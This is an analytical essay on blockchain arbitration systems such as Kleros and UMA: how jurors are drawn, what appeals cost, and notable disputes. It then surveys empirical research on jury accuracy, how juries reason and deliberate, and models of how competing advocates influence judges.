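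Their contract has already named a court. Kleros arranges its courts as a tree, with a General Court at the root and specialized courts, including one for website quality, on the branches. Each court has its own fees, deposits and written policy for jurors. People who stake tokens can't use the same token in courts on separate branches, so they have a reason to pick subjects they know.

When Alice opens the dispute, the contract may require both sides to deposit the jurors' fee. A party who doesn't pay loses without a hearing. If both pay, they submit their evidence, and the winner gets the deposit back.

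Each staked token works like a lottery ticket in the draw. In one example, six people have staked 10,000 tokens between them and the program draws five tokens. Three people are drawn once and a fourth is drawn twice, so the fourth casts two votes and risks two deposits. Kleros allows repeats so that nobody gains by splitting tokens among accounts. The random numbers come from the code that identifies an Ethereum block. Nobody can predict this code, but whoever produces the block can discard it if the code is unfavorable and give up the reward for the block.

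UMA's vote and a jury drawn by lot differ less than *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a rival arbitration system, suggests. *Accord* calls UMA's vote a "weighted plutocracy" and treats the jury as a different mechanism, but someone with 32% of the staked tokens gets 32% of the votes on average under either system. At UMA, that person can never win alone. On a Kleros panel of three, the same person has a 24% chance of drawing at least two of the votes and deciding the case. That chance falls to 15% on a panel of seven, 7% on a panel of 15 and 2% on a panel of 31. Drawing jurors by lot does prevent anyone from knowing in advance which jurors to bribe or persuade.

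The three jurors in the example live in Nairobi, Cusco and Romania and have three days to decide. They can refund Alice, pay Bob or give him another week. The procedure has no stage for questioning either side, and Kluwer Mediation Blog describes it as having "no discussion, no nuance, no probing questions". A gap in Bob's evidence therefore remains unless somebody chooses to fill it.

The option with the most votes wins, even without a majority, so whoever writes the list of options can affect the result. Suppose four of seven jurors want to give Bob more time, but two choose seven days, one chooses eight and one chooses nine. A refund would win with the other three votes.

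Once the ruling is final, the program moves Alice's money and pays the jurors.

### What a third appeal costs

Each appeal doubles the number of jurors and adds one, so panels grow from 3 to 7, 15 and 31. The fees grow in proportion. In the version that allows outside funding, each side must cover the new panel's fees and add a stake, which goes to the other side's funders if that side loses. The side that lost the last round may have to put up a larger stake.

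The table assumes a fee of $20 per juror. The side that won the last round adds a stake equal to the panel's fees, and the side that lost adds twice that amount. These stakes are illustrative, since each contract can set its own.

| Round | Jurors | Juror fees | Last round's winner posts | Last round's loser posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 3 | $60 | – | – |
| First appeal | 7 | $140 | $280 | $420 |
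| Second appeal | 15 | $300 | $600 | $900 |
| Third appeal | 31 | $620 | $1,240 | $1,860 |

A third appeal costs $620 in juror fees, and all four rounds together cost $1,120. The person who brings the third appeal has to post $1,860 and loses all of it if the ruling stands. Nobody would risk that much over Alice's website. If Bob lost the first ruling with $200 at stake, even a first appeal would make sense only with at least a 55% chance of winning.

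A larger panel is a better sample of the people who stake in that court. If 60% of them favor Alice, a panel of three will rule for her about 65% of the time and a panel of 31 about 87% of the time. This helps Alice whether or not the 60% are right. Repeated appeals bring a ruling closer to the majority opinion in the pool, so they correct an unlucky draw but not a mistake that most jurors share.

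After enough appeal rounds, a case moves up to the parent court, where more people have staked but fewer may know the subject. Under the General Court's policy, jurors should look for bribery or another attack on the lower court. If they find none and lack the skills to judge the case, such as the quality of a translation into Korean, they should uphold the ruling. This protects specialist rulings from amateurs, but an honest error by the specialists may also survive.

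### Who benefits when outsiders can pay

Outsiders can fund either side of an appeal, much as investors fund lawsuits. Under the terms in the table, someone who backs the previous round's winner in a third appeal risks $1,240 to gain $1,240, and needs a better than even chance of winning to expect a profit. Someone who backs the previous round's loser risks $1,860 to gain $620, and needs a chance above 75%.

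A party without money therefore has good protection after winning a round. If a rich opponent appeals with a weak case, outsiders can expect to profit by paying for the defense. But they have to notice in time, because when only one side raises the full amount, that side wins by default without another vote, even if it lost the previous round.

A poor party who has lost a round is in a much worse position. Suppose everyone agrees that a larger panel would have a 60% chance of reversing the ruling. No outsider would fund the appeal, because 60% is below the 75% chance an outsider would need, so the ruling would stand even though a larger panel would probably reverse it. A rich party with $10,000 at stake in the same case could profitably bring a third appeal with a 15% chance of success.

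Crowdfunding thus helps the party outsiders expect to win, especially one who has already won a round, and leaves the richer party with an advantage in doubtful cases. Lesaege and colleagues concede that crowdfunding "does not completely resolve" the problem of access. Funders on the two sides bet against each other and pay the jurors out of the pot, so both sides find backers only when people disagree sharply about who will win. Lesaege and colleagues suggest adding a form of insurance in which parties pay a little extra at the start, and the losers' extra payments go toward the appeal fees of people who won a round and need help.

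### What version 2.0 changed

So far, the new version has changed where cases run and what jurors see more than how jurors decide. Kleros opened a beta with a redesigned interface on Arbitrum One, a network built on top of Ethereum. At first, it admitted only existing jurors, testers of the new version, and people on Proof of Humanity, its registry of real and distinct people. The old court still runs alongside the beta, and Kleros plans to move all cases and stakes to the new system once it is secure enough.

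The larger change is a set of replaceable modules called dispute kits. According to Kleros, a kit determines how a court draws jurors, counts votes, divides money and handles appeals. One court could limit each registered person to a single vote, which would weaken the link between wealth and votes there, while another kept drawing jurors by tokens. Kits could also replace plurality voting, in which the most popular option wins, with a ranking of all the options.

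Much of this was unfinished in 2026. Kleros (2025) reported in December that an outside company was still auditing the contracts. In May, Kleros (2026) reported that developers had begun simplifying the contracts and had added a kit for "partial coherence". In the 2021 paper's version of that idea, a juror who ranks the winning option second loses less than one who ranks it last.

Kleros also proposed charging a fee or deposit for evidence, because someone could cheaply overwhelm jurors with irrelevant documents. The deposit would discourage this but could also deter a volunteer with one useful document. The 2021 paper proposed a separate "Process Court" to punish jurors who reveal their votes early or fail to give sensible reasons, since a program can't distinguish a real explanation from random text.

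### What the record contains

*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports more than 1,500 disputes at Kleros and fewer than 50 at Aragon Court, a rival that worked in almost the same way. Kleros had passed 2,000 disputes by the time it announced the 2.0 beta.

Detailed figures come mainly from the 2018 "doge" pilot, in which jurors ruled only on images that someone had challenged. Kleros' *Doges on Trial* covers results up to October 23, 2018.

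| Measure | 2018 pilot | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 135, from 1,035 images | More than 2,000 in total |
| Jurors | 49 accounts with deposits | No comparable figure |
| Unanimous voting rounds | 155 of 189 (82%) | No comparable figure |
| Disputes with at least one appeal | About 39 to 49, by estimate | No comparable figure |
| Rulings reversed on appeal | No figure | No comparable figure |
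| Largest staker's share of deposits | 32% in the median session | No comparable figure |

The appeal estimate is a new calculation from the pilot's totals. There were 54 more voting rounds than disputes, and jurors cast 905 votes. With panels of 3, 7, 15 and so on, those totals are roughly consistent with appeals in 29% to 36% of disputes. This assumes that every dispute had finished its first round and that nearly every juror voted.

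Panels were unanimous more often than the overall split of votes would explain. If each juror had independently voted "not doge" with a probability of 70%, the share of such votes across the pilot, only 37% of three-vote panels would have been unanimous. The jurors were responding to something they had in common, most likely the picture. But most people can recognize a Shiba Inu, so the unanimity rate may be a poor guide to how often jurors would agree about contracts or insurance policies.

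In a quarter of the pilot's sessions, one account held at least 46% of the staked deposits, which gave it at least a 44% chance of controlling a three-juror panel. The largest account's median share fell to 26% after the first three sessions, when more people had learned to take part. For recent years, *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) says that wealthier participants frequently dominate juror pools, but it gives no numbers.

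The biggest gap in the evidence is the accuracy of jurors' decisions. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) found no empirical study of Kleros's error rate and called it "conjecture" that jurors' focal point is the truth. Kleros has since published one example comparing its jurors with a court, from a trial with the judiciary of Mendoza, Argentina. It reports that the jurors unanimously reached the same result as the court in a car accident case, with similar reasoning. That is encouraging, but a random guess would also match a two-way ruling half the time. Kleros plans to give jurors anonymized disputes from a local court, where a judge can adopt or override their decisions. This would provide a more useful comparison if Kleros published all the results.

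Researchers could fill some of the other gaps today. The votes are on a public blockchain, so anyone could count how often a larger panel reversed a smaller one.

### The cat in the snow

In the pilot, Kleros invited people to cheat by offering 2 ether and a digital collectible to anyone who got a cat onto the list of doges. It later raised the prize to 50 ether.

CoinDesk (2018) reports that Tristan Roberts submitted a picture of a cat with an offer to pay jurors 0.3 ether, but gave up because bribing panel after panel would cost more than he could win. If he meant 0.3 ether each, bribing a bare majority on a panel of 15 would have cost 2.4 ether, more than the original prize. At that rate, bribing bare majorities on all of the first four panels would have cost 9 ether, far less than a prize of 50 ether. A growing jury therefore deters bribery only while the prize is small compared with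 the bribes.

Other submitters tried to persuade jurors, and some wrote evidence on the picture because there was no separate place for it. The portrait of the Venetian doge Leonardo Loredan did better with jurors than one of Paolo Lucio Anafesto, whose caption included the words "Believed to be". Kleros suggests that this caveat may have lost the portrait votes, although it was fair, since historians are unsure whether Anafesto existed. Two portraits are weak evidence, but they raise the possibility that honestly expressing doubt hurts the side that does so.

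The attempt that came closest to winning the 50 ether did not go to a jury at first. Someone called Ricky submitted a photograph of an animal in the snow, taken from an angle that hid what it was. Nobody challenged it within 24 hours, so it was added to the list. Ricky then produced other photographs and a news article to show that the animal was a cat, and claimed the prize.

Coopérative Kleros, the company behind the project, refused to pay. Its rules said that a picture "must clearly display a doge or a cat" and excluded "hidden" animals that a normal observer could not see without help. The company argued that the photograph did not clearly show which animal it was. Both sides agreed to let Kleros jurors decide, and the jurors ruled for the company.

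LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* argues that they were wrong because the animal was in plain view, and the rule's only example of a hidden one was a doge a few pixels wide. It adds that the contest was supposed to test whether the system could identify animals, so requiring submitters to identify them made little sense. A reader replied that "clearly display a doge or a cat" could mean that an observer must be able to tell which it is. On that reading, a picture that nobody could classify would be a poor test of how jurors respond to incentives.

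Ricky has the better argument about the word "hidden", while the first part of the rule could support either side. The jurors' explanations did not settle the matter. One who voted for the company agreed that the picture clearly showed an animal with nothing hidden, but added a requirement that people be able to identify it. Another voted for Ricky and wrote "This is clearly a Doge", and the program counted that vote like any other, even though the explanation, if true, would have been a reason to deny him the prize for a cat.

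LexDAO also points out that every juror owned Kleros's token and had reason to want the project to succeed. Drawing jurors at random cannot remove an interest they all share, although it can stop a party from choosing friendly ones. An outside arbitrator would have been a better choice for a claim against Kleros itself.

### A fake executive and a face at an angle

Companies that wanted the exchange Ethfinex to list their tokens had to defend them against challenges before Kleros jurors. In its list of famous cases, Kleros reports that opponents of one applicant, Baer Chain, found suspicious changes to the project's main document, fake social media profiles and a chief technology officer who claimed to belong to a group at Oxford University. A phone call revealed that the group did not exist. The jurors rejected the token across three cases, and a few months later the Chinese government classified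 Baer Chain as a Ponzi scheme.

This is one of the few Kleros rulings with later outside evidence in its favor. The opponents' work made the ruling possible. Jurors reading the application alone might have accepted an impressive title, but once someone had made the phone call, anyone who doubted the result could repeat the call. However, Kleros selected this example itself, and the account doesn't give the votes or describe cases in which a fraud succeeded.

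Jurors have also turned down honest applicants for failing a formal requirement. Grid+, a legitimate project, needed a third-party security audit to list its token. Its auditor, Consensys Diligence, belonged to the company that had helped start Grid+, so jurors decided the auditor was not independent and rejected the listing.

Kevin Owocki, founder of the funding platform Gitcoin, had a similar problem with Proof of Humanity. Its policy required a "front-facing picture", and he was looking away from the camera at an angle. The photograph wasn't needed to establish that Owocki was a real person. The two sides argued at length about how far a face may turn, and someone recorded an hour-long street poll on the question. Jurors earn money by matching one another, so evidence of how ordinary people read the words is relevant to them. The jurors rejected the profile. Owocki could submit another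 picture, so the strict reading did him little harm.

### Insurance claims and a large voter

Some disputes involve far more money. In 2020, Kleros settled two prediction markets worth more than $2.5 million each. One was a bet on whether the United States would report at least 1,000 COVID deaths on any day in the first half of July, and sources disagreed about the daily totals. Participants prepared for the case much as lawyers would. *Kleros Case 302*, an evidence page, includes a video of opening statements and a list of key points. The jurors ruled Yes.

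The most serious dispute about the jurors themselves arose over insurance from a company called Unslashed. Kleros' *How the UST Depeg Opened a New Chapter* explains that anyone can challenge a claim during a review period, and Kleros jurors then decide whether to pay it. People who put money into the insurance pool can lose it when claims succeed.

Eisenberg, in *The Kleros experiment has failed*, alleges that a Kleros co-founder had hundreds of ether in the pool and used several accounts to vote against claims, holding more than half of the votes in some rounds. Eisenberg was involved in one of the cases and says he is biased. He infers who owned the accounts from blockchain records.

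In that case, number 1170, a customer bought insurance on April 1, suffered a loss the same day and filed a claim on April 6. Eisenberg says that Unslashed did not publish a policy with a ten-day waiting period until several days later. The owner of one of the disputed accounts told the jurors that the policy had been available when the loss occurred. Eisenberg says this was false and that jurors repeated it when they explained their votes. If he is right, the account's owner was both a witness and a judge, and Kleros had no penalty for the false statement.

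Others dispute his version. In *Transparency report for $PNK*, a thread on Kleros's forum, one participant accused Eisenberg of trying to defraud Kleros and argued that doing nothing would have been much worse. They also asked for a full public account of what happened and linked to a rebuttal on case 1170.

In case 1213, jurors had to decide whether a claimant had proved that an account belonged to them. Two of the disputed juror accounts voted to reject the claim, saying that no proof had been available when the claimant filed it. Eisenberg contrasts this with case 1170, where the co-founder had wanted jurors to consider a later document. One voter in case 1213 explained that they had now seen enough evidence to approve a new claim, but were rejecting this one so that the challenger would not be penalized for a reasonable challenge. Jurors had to use a single vote to decide both whether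 the claim was valid and whether the challenge had been fair.

In a later round, one of these accounts switched sides and the jurors accepted the claim. The earlier explanation suggests that the evidence of ownership had already convinced someone, and that what remained was to decide who should bear the consequences of its late arrival. Without the vote totals, it is unclear whether the switch decided the case. The UMA disputes in the previous section included no example of a known voter changing position between rounds.

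An appeal offers less protection if one person holds most of the stake in a specialized court. Someone with 55% of the tokens has a 57% chance of controlling a panel of three and about a 71% chance of controlling a panel of 31, so larger panels from the same pool make the problem worse. The remedy is to get the case to the parent court, where more people have staked tokens. If an attacker also has a majority there, the token's holders can copy the system and continue without the attacker's tokens. Kleros had no formal procedure for this in 2021, and Eisenberg doubts that holders would do it over a few insurance claims.

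## How juries decide when the evidence is ambiguous

Kleros has no measured error rate for its jurors, but researchers can partly check ordinary criminal juries because a judge hears the same trial. If the judge records the verdict they would have reached, researchers can count how often judge and jury agree.

### Judges and juries at the same trials

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago made the first large comparison in *The American Jury* (1966). They asked 555 judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s, and found that judge and jury agreed in 78%. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the comparison with 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 and found agreement in 75%. (Theodore Eisenberg, a law professor at Cornell, is not the Eisenberg who criticized Kleros.)

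| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

In most disagreements, the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted. Both sets of figures count hung juries, which fail to reach a verdict, as half convictions and half acquittals. Excluding hung juries raises the agreement rates to 80% and 77%.

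Local agreement rates varied widely around the modern average, from 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Juries in the Bronx and Washington may have differed more from their judges, or plea bargaining may have left those courts with harder cases. Cases that go to trial, like UMA's disputes, are not a random sample of all cases.

Some of the agreement between judges and juries would occur even if nobody looked at the evidence. In the 1950s data, judges would have convicted about 83% of defendants and juries convicted about 68%. A judge and a jury who convicted at those rates by drawing separate lots would still agree 62% of the time.

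### What agreement implies about accuracy

When a judge and a jury disagree about whether to convict, one of them is wrong. With 22% disagreement, their error rates must add up to at least 22%, so their average accuracy is at most 89%. The agreement rate doesn't give a useful minimum for their accuracy, because they could both be wrong when they agree.

A more exact estimate requires two assumptions. Suppose judge and jury are equally accurate, each with probability a of being right, and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

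agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

which gives

a = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)).

An agreement rate of 78% implies that a, the probability that each is right, is about 87%. Judge and jury would then both be right in 76% of trials and both be wrong in about 2%. The equation has a second solution, 13%, which would mean that both are usually wrong. The agreement rate is consistent with either solution, so the 87% estimate also assumes that judge and jury are right more often than not.

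Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so they are likely to share some errors. Suppose a convincing but mistaken witness misleads both of them in 10% of trials, and they err independently in the rest. Overall agreement of 78% would then imply an accuracy of only 77%. The formula would even rate the people drawing lots as 74% accurate, because they agree 62% of the time.

Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, extended the formula to allow for shared errors and for a difference in accuracy between judge and jury. Without these adjustments, and excluding hung juries, the formula puts jury accuracy at 89% for the 1950s trials and 87% for the modern ones. Spencer argues that these figures are probably too high, because judges and juries tend to struggle with the same cases and judges are probably somewhat more accurate. If judges were 10 percentage points more accurate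 than juries, the estimates for juries would fall to 84% and 82%.

Spencer also fitted a statistical model to the modern trials, using judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence. The model estimated that juries were correct in 83% to 85% of cases and judges in 87% to 88%. It also estimated that juries convicted 20% to 25% of the defendants who were not guilty, while judges would have convicted 37% to 39%. Juries acquitted about 14% of the guilty, and judges would have acquitted only 2% or 3%. Judges were more accurate overall because, in the model, nearly three-quarters of the defendants were guilty, so a readiness to convict usually led to the correct verdict.

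These estimates are rough. The figures for innocent defendants have standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points, and the four courts were not a representative sample. The model also cannot fully distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones against whom the evidence looked strong, so evidence that misled both judge and jury would make its estimates too favorable.

### Close cases and complicated cases

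Judges and juries disagree much more often when the evidence is close. In a large subset of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, they agreed in 614 of the 675 cases the judge called clear, but in only 307 of the 516 the judge called close. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) found a similar gap in 289 of the modern trials. The table applies the simple formula to both sets.

| Trials | Who rated the evidence | Agreement in clear cases | Agreement in close cases | Implied accuracy in clear cases | Implied accuracy in close cases |
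|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Judge | 91% | 59% | 95% | 72% |
| 2000–2001 | Judge | 86% | 69% | 92% | 81% |
| 2000–2001 | Jurors | 91% | 59% | 95% | 72% |

The jurors rated the evidence after reaching a verdict, so a difficult deliberation may have made a case seem closer. This could explain why their ratings produce a larger gap than the judges' ratings of the same trials. Even so, the overall accuracy of 87% is a poor guide to close cases, where the same formula gives 72% to 81%, which is probably still too high.

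A case can be complicated without being close. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complex evidence or law explained disagreements between judges and juries. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that Kalven and Zeisel found judges and juries agreed in 79% of personal injury cases, with similar rates in easy and difficult cases. Juries therefore seem able to follow difficult material about as well as judges do. The market on peace with Iran, by contrast, was close but not complicated.

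### Whether close evidence frees jurors to follow their feelings

Kalven and Zeisel asked judges why their juries had disagreed with them. From the answers, they attributed 54% of the disagreements to different views of the evidence, 40% to jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law, 4% to unequally matched lawyers, and 2% to facts known only to the judge.

Kalven and Zeisel developed their "liberation hypothesis" from the way evidence and feelings combined in jurors' decisions. It holds that jurors do not knowingly ignore the law, but when the evidence could support either verdict, they resolve their doubts in the direction they prefer. Close evidence frees them from what Kalven and Zeisel call "the discipline of the evidence".

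The judges were guessing at the jurors' reasons, though, and they were not especially good at predicting jurors. In the modern trials, judges correctly predicted the jury's verdict 81% of the time, according to Farrell and Givelber. Their own preferred verdicts matched the jury's 77% of the time, so trying to think like the jury helped only slightly. Voters at UMA and Kleros may likewise gain little from trying to predict one another instead of answering the question themselves.

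#### Sexual assault trials in Indianapolis

Reskin and Visher (1986) tested the hypothesis in *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions* by interviewing 331 jurors from 38 sexual assault trials. They counted four kinds of evidence that are hard to dispute: a recovered weapon, an injury to the victim, an eyewitness, and other physical evidence. They classed a case as strong if the prosecution had at least two of these and weak otherwise. Juries convicted in 91% of the strong cases and 53% of the weak ones.

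The jurors also described their attitude to crime and their impressions of the defendant and the woman who accused him. These attitudes and impressions explained 6% of the variation in jurors' beliefs about guilt in strong cases, but 42% in weak ones. In weak cases, jurors who mentioned that the defendant had a job rated his guilt almost a point lower on a four-point scale, while in strong cases his job made no difference. Jurors in weak cases were also more likely to doubt his guilt if they disapproved of the woman's moral character.

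This is good evidence that jurors turn to irrelevant facts when they lack better ones. However, the 128 jurors in the weak cases came from only 15 trials, so many of them were reacting to the same defendants. One sympathetic man with a job could have influenced a dozen answers. The interviews also took place after the trials, and jurors who had decided that a man was innocent may have judged his accuser more harshly as a result.

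#### Trials in four cities

Later studies give the hypothesis less support. According to Farrell and Givelber, a 2009 study by Dennis Devine and colleagues found that pretrial publicity and the severity of the charge affected verdicts only when the prosecution's evidence was weak or ambiguous. The defendant's race and attractiveness had no measurable effect, however strong the evidence was.

Farrell and Givelber's study had the advantage of asking jurors directly about their feelings. When judges considered a case close, juries that thought the law unfair were more likely to acquit when the judge would have convicted, as the hypothesis predicts. But across all the trials, jurors' feelings about the law no longer had a clear effect once the analysis included their own ratings of how close the case was. Juries also reported less sympathy for defendants they acquitted than for those they convicted.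 Jurors may have felt sorry for defendants because they were about to convict them, which would make sympathy a poor measure of what caused the verdict.

Some apparent leniency may be a response to evidence that judges discount. Juries acquitted against the judge's view in 23% of trials in which the defense called a witness other than the defendant, compared with 11% of the rest. They also acquitted 44% of defendants who had refused a plea bargain saying they were innocent, and about 21% of the others. Jurors are unlikely to have known why a defendant refused. If innocent people are more likely to refuse for that reason, the juries were responding to real signs of innocence. But guilty defendants may also insist on their innocence when they know the prosecution's case is weak.

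Judges and juries may also agree on how strong the evidence is but differ on how much they need to convict. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges to rate the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. At a rating of 4, judges would have convicted about 65% of defendants, and juries convicted about half. At 5, the rates rose to over 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries. Jurors with a stricter idea of reasonable doubt than judges would produce this pattern even if they had no sympathy for the defendant.

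Yet when researchers in an earlier study asked people how sure they would have to be to convict, judges gave an average of 89% and jurors 79%. Jurors may demand more evidence than they say, or find the same evidence less convincing. The second explanation has some support, since judges and juries placed the evidence in the same broad category (weak, medium or strong) in only 56% of the modern trials.

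The studies show convincingly that when the evidence is closely balanced, other factors can affect a jury's decision. They are less clear about which factors matter most, or whether these also affect judges.

### How jurors turn evidence into a story

Witnesses at a trial rarely describe events in the order they happened. Each knows only part of what happened, and the defendant's motive may be unknown. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's "story model" holds that jurors deal with this by building a story that explains the evidence, then choosing the verdict that best fits the story. In matching the story to a verdict, they may have to decide, for example, whether a man "pinned against a wall" was legally "unable to escape" and could therefore claim self-defense.

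Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, explain that jurors are more likely to accept a story if it covers most of the evidence, avoids contradictions, fits what they know about the world, and has no important gaps. Jurors are also more confident in a story when no other story explains the evidence equally well, which Hastie and Pennington call uniqueness.

The 1995 murder trial of the former football player O.J. Simpson shows why uniqueness matters. The prosecution told a single story, in which he had 78 minutes to kill two people and return home. The defense suggested both that police had planted blood evidence and that careless laboratory work had contaminated it. Neither was a complete account of the murders, but each gave jurors another way to explain the blood.

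Hastie and Pennington write that their theory would have predicted Simpson's acquittal "if it had been given the relevant inputs". This claim is weak because a flexible theory can explain almost any verdict once it is known, and their experiments are better evidence for the theory.

#### The same evidence in a different order

In one early experiment, participants read evidence, gave a verdict and then took a memory test. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) notes that they were not expecting the test. They were more likely to say they recognized statements that belonged to the story behind their verdict, including statements that had never appeared in the evidence. This suggested that they had built stories, but they could have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it.

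Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested whether stories affect verdicts by changing how easily people could construct one. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defense. Each side's statements came either in the order of the events or in the order in which witnesses gave them at the trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty by reason of self-defense. Pennington and Hastie published the full account in 1988.

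| Order of the prosecution's evidence | Order of the defense's evidence | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Witnesses | 78% |
| Witnesses | Witnesses | 63% |
| Events | Events | 59% |
| Witnesses | Events | 31% |

Every group heard the same facts, but the share of guilty verdicts ranged from 31% to 78%. In both the lowest and highest groups, only one side had a clear story. Reordering only one side's evidence had a smaller effect, between 15 and 32 percentage points. Each group had only about 32 students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the 47-point gap between the lowest and highest groups is too big to be chance.

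Whichever verdict was correct, many more students chose the wrong one when only the side arguing for it told a clear story. When both sides told clear stories, that advantage largely disappeared, and the verdicts were close to those reached when neither side did. Students were also more confident when both stories were clear, which Pennington and Hastie had not predicted. Greater confidence would be a poor sign of greater accuracy here, since two well-told stories should make a close case look closer.

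#### Who speaks last

*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) tested whether the side that speaks last has an advantage. The study's 159 participants received four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defense, in a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother whom a jury wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. Some participants estimated the probability of guilt after every piece of evidence, and others only after each side had presented everything.

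Among people who updated after every piece of evidence, the average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution went last and 48% when the defense did. The order made no significant difference among those who updated only after hearing each side's full case. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side piece by piece and the second side as a whole, and the order again made no significant difference.

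People who wait may be fitting all the evidence into one story, as Pennington and Hastie proposed, though the study did not test that explanation directly. In practice, judges may be fairer to both sides if they form an opinion only after hearing everything. Waiting is easier for a Kleros juror with a complete file than for a UMA voter who follows the debate on Discord.

### What deliberation changes

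Juries usually reach the verdict that most of their members favored at the start. Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 juries and found that 69 were unanimous and 10 were evenly split. In the other 146, the initial majority won in nearly 90% of cases, the minority won in about 4%, and the rest ended without a verdict.

*The American Jury* therefore suggests that most persuasion happens before the first ballot. *A Jury of One*, a study of how jurors form opinions and disagree, mentions critics who see no point in deliberation. The first ballots don't show that deliberation is pointless, because many juries talk before they vote. But discussion after the first ballot reversed an initial majority in only about six of the 225 juries, so leaving aside ties and hung juries, it could have made verdicts at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than counting the first votes.

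A majority can win because it has better arguments or because the minority gets tired of disagreeing. Even without discussion, a majority vote is often more accurate than a single juror. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 65% chance of being right, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties. But if misleading evidence reduced each juror's chance to 45%, which is most likely to happen in ambiguous cases, the majority would be right only about 37% of the time.

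Discussion more clearly helps memory. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Steven Penrod and Pennington reported that individual mock jurors remembered about 60% of the facts tested, whereas a jury's members together remembered more than 90%. But a fact that only one juror remembers helps the group only if that juror mentions it and the others believe it.

A jury's composition can affect how much its members use what they know about the case. Samuel Sommers (2006) found that racially mixed mock juries discussed more of the case facts and made fewer factual errors than all-white ones. Better discussion may lead to better verdicts, but the experiment couldn't test this because the case had no known correct verdict.

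Deliberation can also push a jury toward acquittal. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr (1988) found that mock jurors who favored acquittal had more influence than an equal number who favored conviction. This happened under the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but not under the civil standard, where jurors decide only which side is more likely to be right. Under the criminal standard, someone arguing for acquittal needs to raise only one serious doubt that the other side can't answer.

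This may explain part of the difference between juries and judges, but probably not all of it. In preliminary results from PoliSciData's *Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently?*, judges were harsher than even jurors who decided alone.

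## Whether better-funded advocates win in court

Kalven and Zeisel attributed only 4% of the disagreements between judges and juries to unequally matched lawyers. That figure understates lawyers' influence, because a lawyer who convinces both the judge and the jury causes no disagreement. To measure that influence, researchers have to compare similar cases with different lawyers, or give people the same case and change only which side they work for.

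### Why rivals might reveal the truth

A judge may not be able to learn much from people who want to win. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who can withhold information but cannot lie, because the judge can verify whatever they present.

Suppose Bob promised Alice a website with ten features, and the judge can test any feature he demonstrates. If Bob demonstrates six, a judge who knows the contract needs no other evidence to conclude that the other four don't work, since Bob would have shown them if they did. A judge who doesn't know about the other four might be satisfied with six, but Alice can point out that they are missing. Any fact that would change the ruling helps either Bob or Alice, and that person has a reason to present it. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition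 between them can make up for a judge's lack of knowledge and sophistication.

This works only if Alice knows about the missing features and can cheaply prove that they are missing. The judge must also respond only to the facts, but Pennington and Hastie's students gave different verdicts on the same facts when only one side told a clear story.

The argument weakens if some people cannot afford to look for evidence. Suppose half of all defendants have an alibi that an investigator could prove with a store receipt. If every defendant can pay for an investigator, the judge can assume that those who show no receipt have no alibi. If only half can pay, a third of the defendants who show no receipt have an alibi, and the judge cannot tell which ones.

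### When advocates can mislead the judge

Advocates can often exaggerate without getting caught. Vaccari (2021) argues in *Competition in Costly Talk* that a judge can rely on two informed opponents when lying is too expensive for them, but may decide wrongly when they can afford it.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one advocate with two in a model where bigger lies carry larger penalties, such as a damaged reputation. A single advocate makes the same claim for some weak cases as for some good ones, so the judge cannot tell them apart. An opponent limits how much the first advocate can exaggerate, but may also exaggerate in the other direction. The two advocates tell the truth when the case is clear but sometimes mislead the judge when it is close.

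In this model, the judge benefits from hearing the second advocate if lying costs that advocate enough. The result depends on how Sanesi and Vaccari choose among the model's many possible outcomes. In some of the outcomes they don't choose, a very skeptical judge learns almost everything from one advocate and could do worse with two.

Anonymous traders on UMA's Discord server lose little by lying. Under the model, voters there therefore have little reason to trust claims they cannot check, even when someone argues the other side.

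### A model of merits and money

Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, treat a lawsuit as a contest in which success depends on who is really at fault and how much effort each side invests. In a simple model of this kind, side A wins with probability

m·x^g / (m·x^g + y^g).

Here x is A's spending and y is B's. The number m is A's odds of winning if both spend the same amount, and g measures how much spending sways the judge, with zero meaning not at all.

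Suppose m is 3, so that A would win 75% of the time if both sides spent the same amount. If B spends four times as much as A, A's chance falls to 60% when g is 0.5 and to 43% when g is 1. To cancel A's advantage on the merits, B would have to spend nine times as much as A when g is 0.5 and three times as much when g is 1.

| A's chance with equal spending | Outspent four to one, g = 0.5 | Outspent four to one, g = 1 |
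|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 75% | 60% | 43% |
| 90% | 82% | 69% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% |

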